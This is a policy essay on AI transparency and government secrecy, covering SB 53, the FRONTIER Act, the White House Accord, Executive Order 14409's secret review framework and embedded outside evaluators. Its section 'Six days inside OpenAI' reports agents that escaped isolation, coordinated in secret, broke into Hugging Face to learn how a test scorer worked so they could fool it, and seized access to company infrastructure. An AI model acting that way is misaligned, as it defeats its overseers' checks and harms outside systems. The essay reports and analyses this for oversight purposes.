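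Suppose a company reported in March that experts reviewed 90% of those changes and that its models ran unsupervised for minutes at a time. In September, it reported that experts reviewed 20% and that its models ran unsupervised for days. Neither report would help anyone attack a water pump or break a code, but together they would show that the company had handed much of its research to its models within six months. Legislators could then ask whether the company had good reasons for doing so.

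Companies already publish some information of this kind. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Anthropic has reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. These statements show that internal use is extensive, but not how much of the work humans check.

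To address commercial worries, the proposal would have companies publish proportions instead of raw amounts of computing power, and let regulators see some details before the public does. Companies would update capability scores with every major internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. These requests seem modest, but a company with an embarrassing figure has the strongest reason to refuse, so voluntary disclosures will mostly be favorable.

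### Could Washington override the states?

No federal reporting law was in force in early December 2026. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which six members of the House introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would make large developers publish a safety framework, as the states do. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), who co-wrote the bill, says the framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements and the company would undergo an annual independent audit. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary.

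The controversy is mostly about the bill's effect on state law. As introduced, the bill would displace state rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The office of its Republican author, Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), argued that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state ones. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June, which would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Critics couldn't see how this differed from abolishing them, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026).

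A federal rule's effect on state laws depends on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum standard. The June draft gave companies 15 days to report most incidents. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal standard were a minimum, but would otherwise have to accept the longer one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has been rewriting the bill to override only less stringent state laws and to require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

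President Trump has also tried to restrain the states without new legislation. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to consider withholding some federal money from states that had them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order can't block states (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He was right in the sense that the order repealed no state laws and could only lead to lawsuits or financial pressure. The Justice Department set up a team to sue states in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws was still stalled in May, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Earlier, in July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

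SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer could then follow one procedure for both governments.

### The White House Accord

The administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. Each also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

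The Accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), mentions building "trust with customers and the public", but the reports it describes go to a committee of the company's own directors. Its four commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings, the test results or the auditor's name. The Accord also doesn't set a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so readers might not be able to compare two companies' audits even if they saw them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the approach as light regulation, which the President called "self-policing".

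On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor, and should announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

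Of these milestones, only the announcement of the process clearly involves telling the public anything. It will show that a company has a plan, which is worth knowing, but the company could meet every deadline without revealing whether the plan works. The Accord also has no penalty for missing a deadline. SB 53 might provide a little enforcement. If a company falsely claimed that its auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk, California's Attorney General could treat the claim as a misleading statement under state law.

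### Burdens and empty compliance

Developers object that this reporting takes money and skilled people away from other work, including safety work. SB 53's public documents look like a small burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue, especially since an existing system card can serve as the transparency report. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, and companies below the computing threshold have none.

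Exempting small companies is also risky, because a company without much money could still build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary and recommend adapting them as the technology changes. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, though it can only recommend changes.

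The complaint about a patchwork of laws is stronger for incident reporting. Engineers trying to stop a misbehaving agent may also have to help write a report for the EU within two days, another for New York within three and a third for California within fifteen, each using a different definition of an incident. A common form would remove much of this work without reducing what officials learn, and Congress would not have to abolish the stricter deadlines.

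Another objection is that companies will publish documents that satisfy the law but contain no useful information. SB 53 may encourage this, because it penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks. The Attorney General could much more easily show that a company broke a promise to delay release if a model succeeds in five attacks out of ten than a promise to use "appropriate mitigations". Publication helps somewhat, since critics can compare frameworks and question vague ones, and a company that weakens a promise has to explain why. Federal minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act would help more, provided they are precise.

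The same problem affects test results. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the testers counted cheating. If a developer relied on a measure like this in its risk assessment, SB 53 would require it to publish a summary of the result, but wouldn't expressly require it to explain the counting method. An explanation would add perhaps a sentence to the report and seems unlikely to help an attacker.

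## What do governments publish about their own tests of AI models?

California requires large AI developers to publish at least a summary of their risk assessments, but no comparable law requires the United States government to publish the results of its own tests of the same models. One federal office voluntarily published some assessments until June 2026, then stopped just as the government took on a larger role in deciding when new models are released and who gets them first.

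### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The order required the agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret standard tests that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, and the head of the agency that protects civilian government networks. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't mention sharing them with Congress or the public.

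The other was a voluntary framework, which the agencies were to design with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also help the government choose "trusted partners", which get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such models, so a local water company could plausibly become a partner.

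In the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before the model's release. A company that gave the government access on 1 March could give the model to its partners on 31 March and release it to the public in June or not at all.

The order does not make the text of the framework secret. The word "classified" appears in it only once, describing the benchmarking process. The framework must include nondisclosure requirements, but these cover the models that developers hand over.

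The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the agencies define covered models too narrowly. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was average at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus might never reach the threshold.

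### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has published assessments of several models. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites two assessments, from September 2025 and May 2026, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One reported serious security weaknesses, which was useful to any business thinking of installing the model.

Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, gave the instruction to stop publishing about a week after Trump signed the order. The halt was to last while agencies implemented the order. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work, but her quoted remarks neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The same sources described a dispute over who would control model testing. Some officials thought the order gave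 a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and resented Cairncross's growing influence. If they were right, the halt may have had as much to do with rivalry between offices as with dangerous information. However, they would have had a reason to describe it that way if they were losing the dispute.

The halt in publishing is better established than the reasons for it. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* stated as fact that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. The reason reported in June should no longer have applied by then, because the order set a deadline of 1 August for the benchmark and the framework. An official said the administration had finished the framework on time.

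Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, also told AP that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but unless the centre publishes its findings, outsiders can't compare those from before and after the change.

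### Eighteen days in June

The government also showed that it could take a model away from the public. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* from five Democratic senators (Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department directed Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. The department used its export-control powers, which let it restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

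The department cited a national security concern but didn't say what it was. The senators say the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a trick for getting past some of a model's safeguards. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began its lawsuit over the White House framework, gives the same dates for the suspension and its end. It adds that the directive took effect within ninety minutes and that nobody had previously used the export-control authority to control access to an AI model. These are one side's allegations, though the senators also describe the authority as infrequently used.

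OpenAI's part in these events is less clear. According to the senators, it limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. Protect Democracy alleges that the company negotiated a private agreement to supply only partners the government had vetted. It makes this claim "on information and belief", which means it thinks the claim is true but can't prove it yet. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI acted at the government's request. No public order explains what the government asked for.

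There was a good reason to keep the jailbreak secret until Anthropic could fix it, but that doesn't explain why customers couldn't know the rule under which officials may suspend a model, or how a company can challenge the decision. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 had no way to judge whether the model might be suspended again.

The suspension may also make the framework less voluntary in practice. A developer is legally free to withhold its next model from government testers, but it now knows that another part of the same government can shut a model down in an afternoon, so it may prefer to cooperate.

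### A finished framework that nobody could read

On 3 August, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an unnamed official who said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that several technology companies had come to Washington to discuss the current version.

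At this point officials weren't describing the framework as classified. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework wasn't. An official quoted in Protect Democracy's filings said that although some things may be unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

The Protect Democracy memorandum repeats what people briefed on White House meetings told Axios about the framework. They said that it applies to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, if the models' advanced capabilities could threaten national security. It doesn't cover open models, and it apparently doesn't define "advanced" or the threat clearly. During the 30-day review by officials from several parts of the administration, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and restrict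 its own employees' use.

If this account is accurate, the framework covers the models that a government can most easily restrict. Open models cannot be recalled after release, which is a reason to test them beforehand. Excluding them may still be right, since a secret review could burden small laboratories and volunteer programmers. But the public should be able to debate that choice, and announcing it would not help hackers.

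### What the records lawsuit found

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of its participants. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software flaws. It excluded the benchmarks and the threshold from its request, accepting that they were classified. It had received no records by the end of August, so it sued on 1 September and asked the court to order a response by the end of that month.

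The White House's science office then produced the 132 pages mentioned earlier. Marcus published images of many pages of grey redactions. He learned little from the documents except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request as part of an agreement with the government. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed the refusal. The most detailed account is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small website Bot Mutiny, which summarises the government's letter and its index of withheld documents. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages.

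The framework, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another seven pages are a draft executive order from 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The other 46 pages are messages, almost all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The index lists no terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE.

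Even this index reveals that the messages about partners began on 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework. So officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had finished the document that was supposed to govern the process. Outsiders can't tell whether they were following a good draft or deciding case by case.

There is also little on record about legal authority. The published order cites the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws" without naming a particular law. A government may not need much authority to invite companies to a voluntary review, but officials would need a law that allowed them to use the review to hold back a product against a company's wishes. A draft written before the order might not establish which law applied.

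As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal, and the framework was still unpublished.

### Does the government's explanation add up?

For the framework, the government cited Freedom of Information Act exemptions for national security secrets, information that another law protects, and privileged communications inside the government. The letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that officials couldn't separate any harmless part for release.

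The national security exemption is surprising because it covers only properly classified information, and an official had suggested in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or may have been speaking imprecisely about a document with a few classified passages. Officials may also have classified it later. The 2009 classification order allows this even after someone has requested a document, provided a senior official takes part in the decision. A judge could ask which of these happened and when.

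Another exemption is based on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The Act could easily cover a company's report of a flaw, but it's harder to see how it covers seven pages of government procedure, unless they include threat information that a company shared.

The exemption for privileged communications protects frank advice to decision-makers. Courts have generally refused to let agencies hide their "working law", the rules they actually apply, under the privilege for internal deliberations. But the government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can protect finished documents. The government might therefore win in court, even if people have a good claim to know the rules.

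The claim that no part of the framework could be released is the hardest to believe. The framework presumably repeats parts of the order, including the 30-day limit, and the order is public. Even a heavily redacted version could show whether a company can appeal.

Defenders of the secrecy have better arguments than those in the letter. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that tests related to national security may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This argument is convincing for the tests themselves, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most.

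Another defence, from Semafor, is that the government may not have much to hide yet. Semafor compared today's AI models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents, research and regulation, and argued that no agency can truly certify a model as safe. That is a fair warning against expecting too much from a 30-day review, but it doesn't support keeping the framework secret. If the review is modest, people should know, or they might assume that a model on sale had passed a demanding government inspection.

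On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller ones.

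The senators wrote that customers who can't predict when the government will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. That isn't strong evidence, because share prices move for many reasons, but their argument about predictability doesn't depend on it. They asked the administration for its standards, the officials responsible and the appeals process, in an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary.

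Senator Budd, a Republican, agrees with much of the administration's policy. He supports a larger role for the NSA and worries about foreign theft of American technology. In his letter, he still asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on it. His request suggests that security agencies can be in charge of the most sensitive testing without stopping civilian testers from publishing.

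### What Britain publishes

UK AISI has continued to publish results on American models. In April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the institute reported its own tests of the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking problems. It also completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

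The institute also explained why these figures might exaggerate the danger. Its simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute said it therefore couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. This information could help a company decide whether to improve its security without giving attackers instructions for repeating what the model did.

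When the institute described its approach in 2024, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests. It would publish selected results, but leave out material that was commercially sensitive or affected national security. It applied this policy rather cautiously that May, when it published results for five leading models under the names of colours, so readers could not tell which company had made each one. The report on Mythos Preview was much more useful because it named the model.

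The British institute chooses which results to publish and doesn't list the ones it leaves out. No law requires it to publish any particular result. It depends on companies for access to their unreleased models, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. If delays like the one the White House reportedly requested in September became normal, even a very open institute would have less to report.

Funding may explain some of the difference between the two countries. AP reported that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A small centre can't test or explain as much. But a small budget doesn't explain why CAISI stopped publishing in June, since it had published on one before.

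The British report is evidence that a government can publish some cyber test results safely, though not that the NSA could publish all of its own. The American tests may draw on intelligence about real targets or on unpatched flaws, in which case even a score might reveal something. That would be a reason to withhold those results, but a civilian office could still publish results from tests that use simulated networks and known flaws.

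### Which of these secrets are democratic?

The benchmark, the threshold, the framework, the partner list and the results differ in how they do on the six tests for democratic secrecy, but all five do badly on approval by an elected body. Trump was elected, but Congress didn't vote on the order, and voters had little chance to debate it before he signed it. The table covers four of the other five tests.

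| | Does the public know about it? | Has anyone publicly named a specific harm? | Who outside the executive sees it? | When does the secrecy end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Yes, from the order | No | Developers and researchers may see assessments | On a date officials must set when they classify it |
| Threshold | Yes, from the order | No | Developers learn whether their models are covered | As for the benchmark |
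| Framework | Yes, including its title and length | Only "grave damage" in general | Selected AI companies; a judge could inspect it | No public date |
| Partner list | Yes, from the June events and the index | Yes, exposure of confidential customer lists | The AI companies concerned | No public date |
| Results | Only that reviews take place | No | Developers, if officials choose to share them | No public date |

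The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Its existence is public, and the harm from publishing the questions is easy to imagine, though no official has described it. Developers can run their own tests and may notice if the government's assessment looks wrong. But they have commercial interests, and the order doesn't give legislators or independent evaluators a way to check the benchmark while officials are still relying on it.

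Keeping the threshold secret is also defensible, because a developer who knew it might keep a model just below it. But developers can ask whether a model is covered, and they learn a little from each answer about where the threshold is. A company that submits several versions of a model may eventually work it out quite precisely. The public gets no such answers, so over time the secrecy could hide the threshold more effectively from voters than from the companies being tested.

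The case for secrecy is weakest for the framework. The companies it applies to have already seen it, so secrecy doesn't stop them from gaming the rules. A judge can read it privately and has different interests from the officials who wrote it, which is an advantage over the other secrets. But judges often defer to the executive on national security, and a ruling may come too late. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, according to CBS News. Several more models may go through review before a court rules.

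The government has at least named a harm from publishing the partner list. It says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Publication might also tell criminals which hospitals or banks to break into if they want to use a powerful hacking model. These reasons apply to the names but not to the criteria for choosing partners. A small utility that doesn't know the criteria can't apply for access or complain that officials favoured a better-connected company.

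Some test results may need lasting protection, especially if they describe a working attack, but a rough finding about a model already on sale rarely will. The results are also more secret than the framework, because a review can go unannounced, so someone using a new model may not know whether a result exists. People learned of Astra's review because Altman chose to tell a reporter.

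## Who can check secret findings on the public's behalf?

Voters can't rely on a chief executive to tell them about each secret review. If a test result has to stay secret, someone other than its keepers has to read it for them. This is oversight by proxy, the checking of secret matters by legislators, courts, inspectors or auditors in place of the public. An overseer who sees everything but can tell nobody is of limited use, and so is one whom the keepers can send home. The main candidates in the United States compare like this:

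| | What can it see? | Can it compel? | Can it publish? | Who chooses it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislative committee | Briefings, and whatever it knows to ask for | Yes, by subpoena | Rarely without the executive's agreement | Legislators, mostly party leaders |
| Court in a records case | The disputed documents | Yes, it can order release | Yes, though parts of a ruling may be secret | The president and Senate, for life |
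| Inspector general | Nearly everything in one agency | Documents, but not reforms | Unclassified reports; the rest goes to Congress | Usually the president, who can dismiss them |
| Cleared outside auditor | Whatever the appointment covers | Rarely | Usually after a security review | The government or the company |
| Embedded evaluator | Company systems, within agreed limits | No | Yes, with company redactions | The company |
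| Whistleblower | Whatever the job reveals | No | Only at personal risk | Nobody |

Congressional committees have the widest formal powers. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to publish classified information, although the full Senate decides if the president objects. In practice, the committee asks the executive branch to declassify material before releasing it. A member can bypass this process by reading classified information into the record, as Senator Mike Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers in 1971, because the Constitution protects what legislators say in their official work.

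Judges have been able to read classified documents privately in freedom-of-information cases since 1974. But they see only what someone has requested, and the law covers government records, not an AI company's own files.

An inspector general can start an investigation without a request. The Commerce Department's inspector general could ask why CAISSI stopped publishing, and the NSA's could examine the secret benchmark. But inspectors general have weak job security. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had acted unlawfully, but didn't reinstate them.

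Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a good model for a cleared outsider. The reviewer is a lawyer who can read secret intelligence and publishes reports. In 2016 David Anderson, who then held the post, worked with a technical expert to test the intelligence agencies' case for bulk surveillance. He published his conclusions and left out the operational secrets. Executive Order 14409 doesn't create a similar post for tests of AI models.

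### The telephone records

The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records shows how several of these overseers can know about a programme while the public can't judge it. The agency began collecting the records in October 2001 on President Bush's authority alone, and its inspector general learned of this only months later. From May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered telephone companies to hand over their customers' call records every day. The court sits in secret, and at that time it heard only the government's side. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

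The legal basis for the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Anyone could read the Act, but citizens couldn't know that the government and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court took "relevant" to cover the phone records of millions of people nobody suspected of anything.

The court knew a great deal about the programme, but mostly from the NSA. Its orders allowed analysts to search only for phone numbers reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been automatically checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the safeguard had never worked effectively, and for several months he made the agency seek approval for individual searches.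 The court responded to abuse once it heard about it, but it issued no full explanation of why the law allowed the programme until August 2013, two months after the programme became front-page news.

The intelligence and judiciary committees received briefings too. Before Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the Justice Department prepared a classified summary that every member could read in a secure room. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee held briefings but didn't pass on the letter about the summary to other members, so some new members may have voted without knowing what they were renewing.

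Senator Ron Wyden did know. He warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" when they found out how the government had interpreted the Act, but he couldn't tell them the interpretation. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false and still didn't reveal the programme.

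Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a copy of the court's order to Verizon, and the *Guardian* published it on 5 June 2013. The American Civil Liberties Union sued within a week. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was monitoring them. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it could use the order to show that the programme covered it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that section 215 had never authorised the programme, which more than a dozen judges of the secret court had approved.

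Publicity also led to a better account of how useful the records were. Officials had said the NSA's surveillance helped against 54 terrorist plots or other events, but most of these turned out to involve a programme other than the collection of telephone records. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to the secret files, reported that it couldn't identify one threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In June 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. It also let the secret court hear outside lawyers and required the government to publish or summarise the court's important rulings.

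Snowden's leak had costs that outsiders can't measure. He also took documents about spying on foreign targets, and intelligence officials said that some of those targets changed how they communicated. But the government could have disclosed how it interpreted "relevant" in 2006 without naming a company or a suspect, though that might have led a cautious terrorist to make fewer calls. The secrecy around AI reviews is similar because anyone can read Executive Order 14409 but not the framework that determines how it works in practice.

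### Does oversight weaken a state in a conflict?

In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), the political scientist Michael Colaresi argues that checking secrets afterwards can make a democracy stronger. A leader can use secrecy to hide a sound plan or a foolish one. If citizens can never find out which it was, they may be reluctant to supply money and soldiers for it. If they expect a later investigation, they have more reason to support a leader who asks for secrecy now.

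To test this, Colaresi measured three institutions that can expose secrets after the event: the legislature's powers to investigate security matters, freedom-of-information laws that cover those matters, and legal protections for the press. He then compared democracies' scores with their records in international conflicts. Those with stronger oversight tended to do better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that oversight always helps the enemy.

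The evidence is correlational. A country with a capable legislature may also have a capable army, and statistical controls can't remove every such difference. The measures also mostly cover formal powers. The United States had strong committees, a freedom-of-information law and a free press throughout the telephone programme, but they became effective only after a leak. Even so, Colaresi's finding shifts some of the burden of proof onto officials who claim that review after the fact would endanger their country.

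### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six.

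OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it.

The researchers received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. A company's own summary would probably not have been corrected this way.

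The researchers' brief was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover the company's safeguards, its planned repairs or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The researchers couldn't search the company's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

OpenAI disclosed some of the missing material itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites the company's report that agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues didn't see that report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has independent evidence about what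 the agents did, but depends mostly on OpenAI and advisers it chose to explain why nobody stopped them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' account, apart from the general terms of the work. It allowed thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and cut details of how it had trained the main model. The researchers were free to say whether the cuts mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had marked it. Readers have to take the researchers' word for this, but they know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns.

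A less familiar problem was the amount of text. No human could read all the transcripts in six days, so the researchers had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them. The copies produced over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to go further and trace bad behaviour back to the training that caused it, which could take weeks or months. METR can't demand this, but states have more power to demand information, and California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit allows the state to seek internal documents and sworn testimony, though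 OpenAI can ask the court to keep much of that material sealed.

### Evaluators with a desk in the laboratory

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this access, which is that tests on a finished model shortly before release couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

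Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs the company's permission to publish.

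OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, on terms that vary a good deal. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't "employee-like". Its staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was one of these. However, the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down.

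Apollo's team will spend four months at the company. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right. A safety researcher quoted in an NPR report, HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

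Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense when assessors find a working method of attack, but not when they find that managers ignored a warning.

### Capture, skill and leaks

Overseers who need the goodwill of the people they check may go easy on them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

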